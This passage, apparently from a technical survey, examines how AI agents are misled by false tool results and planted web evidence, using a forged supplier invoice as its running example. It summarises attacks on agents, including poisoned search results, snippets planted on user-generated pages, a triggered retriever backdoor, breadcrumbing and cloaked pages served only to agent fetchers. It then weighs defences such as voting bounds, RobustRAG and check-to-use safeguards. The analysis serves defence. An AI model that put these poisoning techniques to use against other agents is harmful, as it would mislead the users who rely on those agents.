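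The models all date from 2024 and most are small, so their exact scores probably don't carry over to current agents, although the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that current agents share the habit. The false evidence in the table's HotpotQA rows was crude, consisting of paragraphs about other subjects. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps while searching, without believing anything false. When the false evidence came from pages related to the question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still less than half its score with no feedback.

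A single false search result did much less damage than repeated false results. Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1 when only the first search returned false evidence and later searches returned true evidence. The forged invoice in the Acme example is closer to the repeated case, because it stays in the mailbox and the agent sees the same false content each time it looks.

### Rejecting evidence with nothing to replace it

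Zhang and colleagues next tried to filter out the false evidence by drawing two results independently for each search. The filter accepted the evidence only if at least half of all the distinct words in the two results appeared in both. Otherwise, it returned a message to the agent that there were no results. In the recorded tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the filter never let a false result through.

The filter was much less effective at improving answers. With 70 percent of results false, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8, probably because an agent that rejects a result has to answer from memory. Llama-3.1-8B could rarely do this correctly, scoring only 2.9 on these questions with no feedback. Qwen2.5-7B's results showed the same pattern across questions. The filter raised its success rate by 50 percentage points on the 60 questions it could answer without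 feedback, and lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. Zhang and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the results did not consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

When half the results were false, the filter also apparently discarded about half of the true ones because each was paired with a false one. It accepted only 23 percent of all results, close to the 25 percent chance that both draws in a pair were true.

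Querying twice worked here because the false results were random paragraphs, which seldom match. It would not expose a forged invoice, which would be the same each time the agent fetched it. Nor would it have helped in the calculator test, because the researchers made the tool return the same wrong answer whenever the agent repeated the sum.

F1 also gives a missing answer and a wrong answer the same score, zero. A company would much rather pay Acme late than pay a thief, so rejecting bad evidence is worth more in payments than these results suggest. But no model learns Acme's account number in training, so an agent that rejects the number on the invoice cannot pay until it gets one from another source.

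### A second attempt and a second check

When a tool in a company reports a wrong figure, the correct one often still exists. Tao and Yin (2026) built a benchmark, ToxicBench, to test this situation in *When Tools Silently Lie*. The agent answers questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. A program between the agent and its tools lets each call run and then alters the result, for example by attaching the right amount to the wrong store. The table is not changed, so the agent can still find the correct answer by rereading the rows.

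When a program altered tool results, a GPT model's success rate on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks fell from 92–99 percent to 59–67 percent, a drop of 26 to 39 points. In 14 to 26 percent of the runs with this program, the agent never received a false result, so the effect was probably larger in the runs where it did. A smaller test in the LangGraph framework used only numerical tasks that every model could solve with unaltered results. With altered results, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 32 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 68 percent of the time.

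Tao and Yin then compared ways of using a second attempt, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5. Their control was a plain retry, in which the agent starts the task over without seeing its first answer and the second answer counts. Without this control, an experimenter could credit a verification prompt with an improvement that came from trying again.

| Method | Success with one false return | Average time |
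|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain retry | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Same, with a checklist of common errors in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain retry performed better, but its task was easy because the program corrupted only the first suitable return, so the tools' output was no longer corrupted by the second attempt. The automatic scorer may also have underrated the instruction to verify, giving it a success rate of 80 percent. When people scored 20 tasks by hand, its rate was 100 percent, the same as the plain retry's. These results suggest that the instruction added no measurable benefit to a second attempt.

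*When Tools Lie* (2026) also corrupted at most one tool call per problem, for agents doing mathematics. Accuracy fell most when the agent verified nothing, and making the agent reflect on its results recovered much of the lost accuracy.

A second attempt did not help when its evidence was also false. In a separate experiment on 24 tasks, Tao and Yin controlled what evidence the second attempt received. Given true evidence, plain retries succeeded 48 times out of 48 and reviews of the first answer succeeded 47 times. Given fully corrupted evidence, both methods failed all 48 times.

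They also ran 1,572 trials in which each return had a 25 to 100 percent chance of being false. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check after receiving a false return and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check returned corrupted evidence, so the agent never saw the correct answer. The other 23 each included at least one honest return, but the automatic scorer could find the correct answer in those returns in only one trial.

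Other agents detect an error and still fail to fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that do programming and system tasks from a command line. The agents checked their finished work 99.5 percent of the time. The checks exposed 61 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49 percent of those, or about 30 percent of all wrong solutions. These were the agents' own mistakes, not planted data, but the lesson also applies to the Acme agent's log, where an entry reading "account verified" records only that a check took place.

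A study of financial agents had a similar result. According to Tao and Yin, *Sell Me This Stock* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that verified their own work or detected contaminated data did not necessarily give better recommendations when the tool data was manipulated.

### Missing answers and wrong answers

*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (Xu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incomplete returns, such as an error message or a cut-off record, from inconsistent ones, which look normal but contradict other information. When a return is incomplete, the agent should usually retry or carry on with less information. When a return is inconsistent, the agent should check the claim against an independent source.

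They tested whether the two kinds are distinguishable at the moment a return arrives, using the model's own probabilities. For a return $x$ of $|x|$ tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), they computed how surprising it was in a context $c$:

$$S(x \mid c) = -\frac{1}{|x|} \log P(x \mid c).$$

They did this once with only the tool's description as context ($c_0$) and once with the whole conversation added ($c_1$), and took the difference,

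$$G(x) = S(x \mid c_1) - S(x \mid c_0).$$

The conversation normally makes a return easier to predict, so $G$ is negative. If the return contradicts the conversation, $G$ should rise.

The tests used a retail customer-service benchmark and one small model, Qwen3-8B. Error messages were easy to spot because they were more surprising than the normal return in all 53 cases, even without the conversation. A false payment identifier raised $G$ in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct identifier had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the other six. A false order status raised $G$ in 26 of 46 cases, about what chance would give, because spotting the contradiction often required reasoning about the shop's rules.

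The false status could still do harm. It changed the most likely next step in 6 of the 20 cases where the model had some real uncertainty about what to do next. Sometimes it pushed the agent towards a tool that alters an order when the agent should have read more first. A monitor that looks only for surprising returns would miss these cases.

For the Acme plan, this is a reason to fetch the account number from the supplier register before opening the invoice. A different number on the invoice would then contradict the one already in the agent's context. But ordinary code can compare two account numbers exactly, so the method is more useful for conflicts that nobody anticipated.

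### What instructions, labels and training add

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models.

| Instruction | Adoption, search | Accuracy with true search results | Adoption, summaries | Adoption, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the return with what you know | 67.6% | 90.9% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
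| If they conflict, make one different query for independent evidence | 70.0% | 94.2% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| State any conflict in the answer | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Telling agents to compare returned results with their own knowledge reduced adoption of false answers most for search and summaries, but it also made some of them distrust true results. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with true search results fell from 90.7 to 71.5 percent. Telling agents to make a further query did not, on average, lower accuracy with true results, but its benefit varied widely by model. In the code test, it nearly halved GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate, from 60.4 to 31.3 percent, and left Gemma-4-31B's unchanged.

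The search figures probably understate how much a further query can help, because the researchers had falsified the results of that query too. But they show that the instruction is weak protection when every available source repeats the same falsehood. Zhang and colleagues got similarly modest gains, of 1.4 to 5.7 F1 points, by warning agents that feedback might be unreliable.

Labeling false search results had even less effect. When Yang and colleagues marked them as low in reliability and told the agents to consider the mark, adoption fell only from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. Without that instruction, none of the labels they tried had a reliable effect on average. The integrity labels in SPA and CaMeL can be more effective because separate software enforces them, regardless of how the model interprets them.

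Training also did little to help. The researchers fine-tuned three models on search tasks in several ways, including rewarding correct answers and showing examples of agents resisting false results. The most consistent method trained models to prefer a response that resisted the false answer over one that adopted it, but this lowered the adoption rate by at most 4.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B to copy examples of resistance raised its adoption rate by about 10 points. The training sets had only a few hundred examples, so larger ones might do better.

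For the Acme agent, the choice of remedy depends on where the false number comes from. A plain retry will probably fix a misread digit or a one-off failure of the document reader, though it doubles the time, but it will not fix a forged invoice. Instructing the agent to make another query can help with a forgery, provided the query goes to a record the thief could not have altered and ordinary code blocks the payment when the two numbers differ.

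## Cross-checking sources when some may be planted

Suppose an agent asks three sources whether an account belongs to Acme, and each gives the right yes-or-no answer 90 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

If all three sources copied the same record, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority is only as accurate as a single source, at 90 percent. Accuracy is also 90 percent if only two share an origin, because those two always agree and so decide the vote.

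The agent could be stricter and act only when all three sources agree. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, three independent sources would all be wrong one time in a thousand. They would disagree 27 percent of the time, and someone would have to investigate each disagreement. The extra work may be worthwhile for payments. But three copies of one source never disagree, so the agent would get no warning in the 10 percent of cases where they are all wrong.

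This arithmetic assumes that wrong answers are accidental. A planted source has content that someone wrote or altered to mislead the agent. The attacker chooses when it is wrong, so its past accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right now.

### How many planted sources a vote survives

Assume that every honest source gives the right answer and that at most $f$ of the $n$ sources are planted. The honest sources are sure to win a majority vote only if $n - f > f$, that is, if

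$$n \ge 2f + 1.$$

A majority vote needs at least three sources to outvote one planted source, and five to outvote two. If at most $f$ sources are planted, the agent can stop as soon as $f + 1$ sources have given the same answer, because at least one of them must be honest. Nobody can observe how many sources are planted, so the agent's owner has to assume a value for $f$, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real number is higher.

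The $3f + 1$ bound from distributed computing doesn't apply to an agent checking an account, because the agent decides alone and it doesn't matter what a planted source would have told anyone else. Around 1980, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved that a group of computers exchanging unsigned messages needs at least $3f + 1$ members to reach a common decision when $f$ of them are faulty. This problem, called Byzantine agreement, is harder because a faulty computer can send "yes" to one member and "no" to another, and the honest members must still all decide the same way.

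The agent does need the larger number of sources, $3f + 1$, if some may fail to reply. If it asks $n$ sources, it can count on only $n - f$ replies. The silent sources may all be honest, so $f$ of the replies may still be planted. The agent then needs $n - f \ge 2f + 1$, which is $n \ge 3f + 1$.

### Counting pages and counting origins

On the open web, the attacker chooses $f$, because anyone can publish another page for almost nothing, whereas a company has only a few registers and ledgers. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Honest pages were unlikely to outnumber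 the fakes because there was no real product to review.

The agent would do better to count origins than sources. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava developed a way to detect copying between sources using only the data. It looks for shared mistakes, because independent sources often agree on the one correct value but seldom make the same mistake.

In a simple version of their model, each source is wrong about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of facts, each fact has $m$ equally likely wrong values, and a copier takes a fraction $c$ of its values from the other source. For each fact that both sources cover, one can work out how much more likely the observation is if one source copied than if both worked independently:

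$$\text{same correct value: } \frac{1 - \varepsilon + c\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{same wrong value: } \frac{cm + \varepsilon(1 - c)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{different values: } 1 - c.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $m = 100$ and $c = 0.8$, these come to about 1.09, 800 and 0.2. One shared mistake is therefore as much evidence of copying as nearly 80 shared correct values.

The software has no list of mistaken values, so it starts with a guess, such as the result of a simple vote. It uses that guess to estimate which sources copy others and how accurate each source is. It then gives the copies less weight, votes again, and repeats until the answers stop changing. In the researchers' example, five sources list the employers of five people, two of the sources copy a third, and a simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

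This reasoning suits account numbers because $m$ is enormous. If two records contain the same wrong account number, they almost certainly got it from the same place. The method is weaker against planted pages, because it needs sources that overlap on many facts, and a batch of new pages about one product or account overlaps on very few. If the planted pages also outnumber the accurate ones in the first vote, the software starts by treating the false value as correct, and the planted pages' agreement then looks like agreement among accurate sources.

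### When one page is enough

Agents that read ten search results together often accept a false claim that appears on only one of the pages, even though a majority vote across the pages would reject it.

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 test cases, sixty for each of five risks, including misinformation, hidden advertising and prompt injection. For each case, a language model wrote one unreliable page, and the test software added it to the real results of the agent's first search. The tests covered 17 models in three agent designs. Attacks succeeded most often, in 90.5 percent of cases, against GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design, where the model receives the search results for the user's question and answers from them. Reasoning models and agents that made better use of their searches resisted more often.

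The 90.5 percent figure is a worst case because the model was small and is now old, the figure covers instructions as well as false facts, and the researchers kept only cases in which the attack had worked on a baseline agent. Unreliable sources are also a threat without an attacker. In an ordinary sample of searches, Dong and colleagues classed 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results (4.3 percent) as coming from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. When they gave an agent 1,000 health questions with and without search, searching reversed its yes-or-no answer 46 times, often in favour of a risky or unproven treatment.

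The clearest evidence that agents do not count sources comes from *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks, running each agent with three models. Deep research agents search over many rounds and write a report. For each task, the researchers chose a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it but contained no instructions to the agent.

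| False documents available | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

The fifth false document mattered less than the first, which suggests that the agents were not weighing the number of sources. Position in the search results hardly mattered. Documents that looked like academic papers succeeded 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those that looked like social media posts. Timing mattered most. A false document succeeded 85.5 percent of the time when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, but 40.5 percent when it was there from the start, probably because later research could displace it.

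The adoption rate for Google's Gemini Deep Research, by contrast, rose from 27 percent with one document to 54 percent with three, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues could not alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources, which may have raised or lowered the adoption rate.

The models could recognise these documents as misleading. Before the tests, five models with web search, including three that later ran the research agents, examined each document separately. The researchers kept only the documents that all five classed as misleading. Checking each document separately before its content reaches the report therefore looks more promising than trusting the agent to notice misleading content while it writes.

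Checking afterwards helped less reliably. On DeerFlow, the researchers tried a prompt that demanded verification, a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, and both together. Without a defence, the adoption rate was 60 to 76 percent, depending on the model. Both defences together cut it to 15 percent at best, but left it at 62 percent with one model, worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same pool of documents as the first, so it could find the planted ones again and take them as confirmation.

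### Many searches that return one page

A research agent may run dozens of searches for one report, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that these searches often cover less of the web than their number suggests. Across 176 questions, 17 to 23 percent of the addresses that three open research agents retrieved were pages with user-generated content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. The agents also kept retrieving the same few pages, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

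Anyone can add text to many of these pages, so an attacker doesn't need to create a website or get it ranked highly in search results. The researchers simulated this by altering the agents' search results, without changing the live web. They added as few as 13 words to the search snippet of a single page. The altered page reached the agent in 57 to 76 percent of runs. In those runs, 38 to 51 percent of the reports mentioned the promoted product or business. Adding the text to a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4 percent of the words, gave similar rates of 30 to 53 percent.

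These attacks promoted made-up restaurants and similar things, so other pages were unlikely to contradict them. Altering one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10 percent of the time on 460 high-risk questions about medical supplements, a lower rate but a more worrying result. Excluding all user-generated pages blocked the attack but made the reports worse, since those pages also contain real experience that is hard to find elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because they would have had to publish the planted text where real users could find it.

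Further searches are no check if the search tool is compromised. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a retriever (the program that picks documents for an agent) trained to promote one chosen document whenever a question contains a trigger. It returned that document in every round of searching for 99.8 to 100 percent of such questions, however the agent reworded its query. Although the document was an ordinary article about Pavia Cathedral, the F1 score of the agent's answers fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched for about one round longer without recovering. The document appeared in fewer than 3 percent of runs on questions without the trigger, so routine testing would probably not reveal the fault.

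Breadcrumbing, an attack that Xuebin Li and others published in August 2026, places one planted entry in the results of every search. Luo and colleagues explain that agents often dilute a single planted page by following up and cross-checking, but that coordinating the entries across a whole investigation raises the success rate considerably. Each new search then seems to confirm the last. They argue that researchers should measure an attacker's strength by the number of entries per round of searching. That seems right, because one entry in every round keeps supplying apparent confirmation, while an agent can move on from ten planted pages that appear in a single round.

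For the Acme agent, five searches through one search provider therefore count as one source if the concern is the provider. The same applies to five pages by one author if the concern is the author. A log that records only the number of searches would not show whether the results share a provider or an author.

### Evidence made to look independent

Bi and colleagues measured what happens when planted pages include their own corroboration. They built a collection of 72,039 real web pages and added 770 planted ones that promoted invented brands. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages the same, and varied only how the pages presented the claim. At the lowest level, a page only stated the claim. At the next, the claim appeared inside a natural-looking guide or ranking. At the highest, the pages added ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback that seemed to support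 it.

Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions at each level. For four of the agents, the table gives the share of answers that recommended an invented brand, counting only answers where the agent had seen one. Even a phrase such as "worth considering" counted as a recommendation.

| Agent | Plain assertion | Apparent evidence | Plain assertion, with a warning in the prompt | Apparent evidence, with a warning |
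|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |

Bi and colleagues call this pattern a corroboration trap. On a scale from 0 to 2, the agents' average score for recognising unreliable evidence fell from 1.02 for plain assertions to 0.33 for the best-supported ones. The agents' final recommendations followed this pattern less closely, and Kimi K3's barely changed without the warning.

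The warning told agents to be cautious about what they found. With it, the share of runs in which the agent sought and found independent evidence rose from about 2 percent to 17 percent. That share was the same at all three levels, yet recommendations of invented brands rose from 28.6 to 38.6 percent. Less checking therefore does not explain why agents fell for the better evidence more often.

The effect of checking is harder to judge because, with the warning, agents first accepted the brand and then obtained independent evidence in only 23 runs. They then rejected the brand in 9 of 11 runs at the lowest level, 6 of 9 at the middle one and 2 of 3 at the highest. Those numbers are too small to show a trend, but they suggest that checking independent evidence usually works. The more common problem was that agents seldom did so. The warning also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question,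 increased token use by about a quarter, and made every agent's answers slightly less useful.

Planted evidence can be true. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes an attack that adds true but distracting records to a search agent's results. Each added record must resemble the agent's query. Luo and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Comparing such a record with other sources would only confirm it, because the record is correct, though irrelevant.

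### Changing what the agent compares

Agents do seem to side with the majority in one situation, when honest pages cover the same question as the planted ones. In their experiment with made-up product criteria, Luo and colleagues also tried a more obvious attack, three pages that simply praised the attacker's product as the best. The agents read and cited these pages in almost every run, but chose the product in none of 100 runs on well-covered topics and in 6 of 100 on topics with few pages. The honest reviews did cover the same question here, and they outweighed the praise.

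The invented criterion worked better (16 and 28 runs in 100) because no honest page discussed it. In 72 percent of runs on well-covered topics and 88 percent on thinly covered topics, the agent searched for the criterion by name in a later round and found the attacker's pages. At least 96 percent of the reports mentioned it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote about the criterion in every report, but it rarely decided the ranking, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in nearly half of its runs on thinly covered topics.

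The researchers then compared four defences on these two models.

| Defence | Chose the attacker's product, under attack | Chose the best product, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages that contain instructions | 20.0% | 100% |
| Drop searches that stray from the user's question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence that a single site led the agent to | 15.0% | 100% |

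The filter for instructions failed because the pages contained no instructions. Dropping stray searches blocked some searches for the criterion, but the agent often came across the attacker's pages in the first round anyway. The same defense cut the rate of contaminated research from 38.5 to 18.3 percent in a test by Yue Pan and others, though that test used only ten questions. Telling the agent to cross-check helped most, but mainly by making it less willing to choose anything. Even with no attack, it gave no recommendation in 12.5 percent of runs.

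Marking evidence by how the agent found it is the most interesting of the four ideas. If one site mentions a criterion and the agent then searches for it, every page it finds will mention the criterion too, so their agreement isn't evidence that the criterion matters. Such pages are marked so that the agent doesn't let them decide the result. But the rule depends on how many sites mention the criterion, so an attacker could avoid it by mentioning the criterion on a second site. Against that attack, the defence lowered the attacker's success rate only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

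The products, pages and agent in this experiment were all artificial, and each well-covered topic had only 18 honest pages, so the percentages are weak evidence of how commercial research tools would perform. The defences would probably fail in those tools too, because the failure follows from how they work.

### Answering from each source separately

When an agent reads ten pages together, there is no fixed limit on how much one of them can influence its answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which creates such a limit. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer from its own group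 but can't affect the answers from the other groups.

Free-text answers are harder to combine than account numbers because the same answer can be worded in different ways. If the question is which mountain is highest, one group may produce "Mount Everest", another "Sagarmatha" and a third "Everest is the highest", and a simple count would treat these as three different answers. RobustRAG offers two methods for combining such answers. One counts keywords across the answers and keeps those that appear often enough, and the other combines the model's probabilities for each next word.

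To see how the guarantee works, suppose we check ten pages, each in its own group, for the city where Acme has its head office. Seven give Leeds, two give York, and one gives no answer. At worst, an attacker who replaces a page turns a vote for Leeds into a vote for York, which shrinks the lead by two votes.

| Pages replaced | Leeds | York | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Leeds |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Leeds |
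| 2 | 5 | 4 | Leeds |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | York |

Leeds keeps its lead even if an attacker replaces any two pages, whatever the new text. In general, a lead of $L$ votes survives $k'$ replaced pages if $L > 2k'$.

RobustRAG's certificate makes a promise of this kind about answers in free text. Take one question, the $k$ passages that an honest search returns for it, and a measure $M$ that scores an answer against the correct one. The certificate is a number $\tau$ such that

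$$M(r) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every answer } r \text{ the system could give after an attack on at most } k' \text{ of the } k \text{ passages.}$$

The attacker may know exactly how the defence works and write anything in those passages. But $\tau$ applies to only one question, and for some questions it is zero, which means there is no guarantee. Computing it also requires the correct answer and the clean passages, which are available in a benchmark but not to a user with a live question.

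A live agent can still use the vote count. If Leeds is ahead by more than $2k'$ votes and at most $k'$ pages were replaced, Leeds would have won without the replacements. A lead of five to four gives no such assurance if even one page may be planted. If the honest pages are wrong, the vote will preserve their mistake.

Later systems relax the counting in different ways. Luo and colleagues list TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages to filter out suspicious ones, and InstructRAG, in which the model explains how the passages lead to its answer. They also list Astute RAG, which compares the passages with information the model learned in training. Zeyu Shen and others proposed ReliabilityRAG in 2025. It looks for the largest set of documents that do not contradict one another, and favours more reliable ones, such as those that rank higher in search. It keeps a provable guarantee, again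 for a limited number of corrupted documents. Favouring reliable sources makes sense if they are harder for an attacker to alter, but the Reddit results show that anybody can edit some high-ranking pages.

All these methods need most of the retrieved evidence, or at least most of the evidence that bears on the answer, to be honest. Luo and colleagues add that existing guarantees cover only one round of retrieval. In a research agent, a page from the first round can influence the next search, as the invented criterion did, and the attacker may have written most of the results of that search. An attack on one passage out of ten in the first round can grow to eight out of ten in the second, far beyond any $k'$ the certificate covered. Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from two pages, because there may be no group that contains both.

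### Pages that differ for agents and people

A person who doubts an agent's sources can open the pages it cited, but this check works only if the person sees what the agent saw. Websites have long shown search engines one version of a page and human visitors another, which is called cloaking. The programs that fetch pages for research agents also have recognisable features, so a site could show a false version only to them. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed examined this attack on agents, so we can't tell from their review how common it is or how well it works.

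Luo and colleagues suggest fetching each cited page again from an independent place and comparing the two versions. The agent should also save the text it read. Otherwise, a clerk who opens Acme's website to check the account number might find the correct one and conclude that the agent had misread it.

### Counting break-ins for the Acme invoice

Suppose the agent has found five records of Acme's account number. The email, the PDF invoice attached to it and Acme's web page show a new number. The buyer's supplier register and its bank's record of last year's payments to Acme show an old one. If the agent simply counts documents, it will favor the new number by three to two.

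| Record | What a thief would need in order to change it |
|---|---|
| Email from Acme | Access to Acme's mailbox |
| PDF invoice | Access to the same mailbox |
| Acme's web page | The site's password, which the thief can reset through the mailbox |
| Buyer's supplier register | Access to the buyer's system, or a clerk there who believes a forged email |
| Bank's record of past payments | Access to the bank |

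A thief with access to Acme's mailbox could have produced all three records of the new number. To fake the old number, someone would have had to break into both the buyer's register and the bank. The earlier rule is therefore better stated in terms of break-ins. To withstand $f$ break-ins, the company should accept a number only if faking every record that shows it would take at least $f + 1$ break-ins. With $f = 1$, the email, the PDF and the web page together fail this test, and ten more pages from Acme's website would not help.

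The two older records pass, but both are out of date if Acme really has changed banks, so the agent should not pay either account until Acme confirms one of them.

A call to the phone number on file can provide that confirmation if the phone number is stored separately from the account number. In many companies, both are in the same entry of the supplier register. Anyone who can edit the entry can change both, so the call and the register count as one source. If the phone number were kept in a separate system, with different people allowed to edit it, the thief would have to break into both systems.

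## Acting before the checked facts change

Suppose a clerk calls Acme at 9 a.m. to confirm the account, the agent checks the order and the ledger, and the payment goes out at 11 a.m. In those two hours, a colleague could cancel the order or pay the bill by hand. The time between checking a fact and acting on it is the check-to-use gap, known in security as time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU).

A fact can also be already out of date when the agent checks it. If the ledger updates overnight and a colleague paid the bill this morning, the ledger still lists the bill as unpaid. Acting sooner shortens the gap between the check and the payment but doesn't correct the record, and repeating the lookup today would return the same result. The agent needs a fresher source, or at least the time the source last updated its record.

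### How long a fact stays true

A simple model covers both problems. Let $a$ be the age of the data when the agent fetches it, $g$ the check-to-use gap, and $T$ the mean time between changes to the fact. If changes come at random and at a constant average rate, then

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = e^{-t/T}, \quad\text{where } t = a + g.$$

With $T$ at 24 hours, a fact that is two hours old still holds with probability 0.92. If a plan depends on five such facts, each changing independently, all five still hold with probability $0.92^5$, or about 0.66. To be 99 percent sure that a single fact still holds with the same $T$, the agent has to act within about 14 minutes of the time the data describes. To be 99 percent sure of all five, it has to act within about 3 minutes.

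If suppliers change banks about once in ten years, a two-hour gap between checking an account number and using it adds about two chances in 100,000 that the number is wrong. A register entry that nobody has confirmed for a year, however, has nearly a one in ten chance of being out of date. For the account, the agent should therefore focus on the entry's age, $a$. An order that colleagues edit every day could also change during the gap, $g$, so the agent should check the order last.

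The model fails when an attacker chooses when the facts change. A thief with access to the supplier register could replace Acme's account number just after the agent checks it and restore the old one after the payment. The rate of past changes is then irrelevant, and even a very short gap between the check and the payment may be long enough for the swap.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) scripted sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as deleting a file or granting a role, while other programs changed the same records. One of their safeguards read and checked the record, then wrote the change as a separate step. When the other programs acted at random times, this safeguard allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2 percent of attempts in any setting, whereas writing without a check was unsafe 66.0 percent of the time in one busy setting. When the researchers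 forced the other programs' changes into the gap between the check and the write, the safeguard allowed unsafe writes 45.5 percent of the time, the same rate as writing without a check.

### Measuring the gap in agents

Few researchers have studied this problem in agents. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found only two about the gap between a check and the action that relies on it.

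The earlier of the two, by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced a benchmark called TOCTOU-Bench. It consists of the 66 AgentDojo tasks that take at least two tool calls. The researchers labelled 56 of them as potentially vulnerable, because one call reads something and a later call assumes that it has not changed. They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
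- A monitor watched for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had picked out in advance from the tools' descriptions. It detected only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model did not stop to think between them, cut the average gap in the Slack tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three runs across 66 tasks. The 12 percent is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' labels, which marked most of the tasks as vulnerable. If they used the monitor to count vulnerable runs, its 14 percent detection rate would explain the low figure, and the real share would be much higher. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, although it helps only with pairs of calls that someone has identified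 as risky. The study also counted opportunities for an attack without testing how often an attacker could use them.

### Web pages that change while the model thinks

The gap between checking and acting is longer for agents that use a browser, since the model may take ten seconds to choose each click and the page can change in the meantime. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes home page. The agent looks at the page and decides where to click. An advertisement then loads over that spot, and the click opens the advertiser's site.

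Researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, for instance by covering a link with a pop-up. Others changed a value. On one, the price of a plane ticket rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it, although the user wanted the ticket only if it cost $600 or less. On the rest, something expired, such as a one-time password.

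Every agent failed every test with a changing value or an expiry. Three of the ten agents handled the layout changes because they identify a button by its place in the page's code, not its position on the screen. If the button disappears, their click usually fails instead of landing on something else. Some of the tests were strict. An agent failed if it reported a Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old, which is a less serious mistake than buying the $700 ticket.

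The researchers' defence uses functions built into the browser to record changes to the page while the model is thinking. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if it shows any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this to OpenAI's sample browser agent and ran each of the 14 tests ten times. The agent failed at least once in every test without the defence and never failed with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no difference.

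A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the click. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from $b_1$ to $b_2$ seconds, and an attacker schedules one change to the page. The change lands in a remaining gap of $w$ seconds with probability at most

$$\frac{w}{b_2 - b_1} = \frac{0.13}{15 - 10} = 2.6\%.$$

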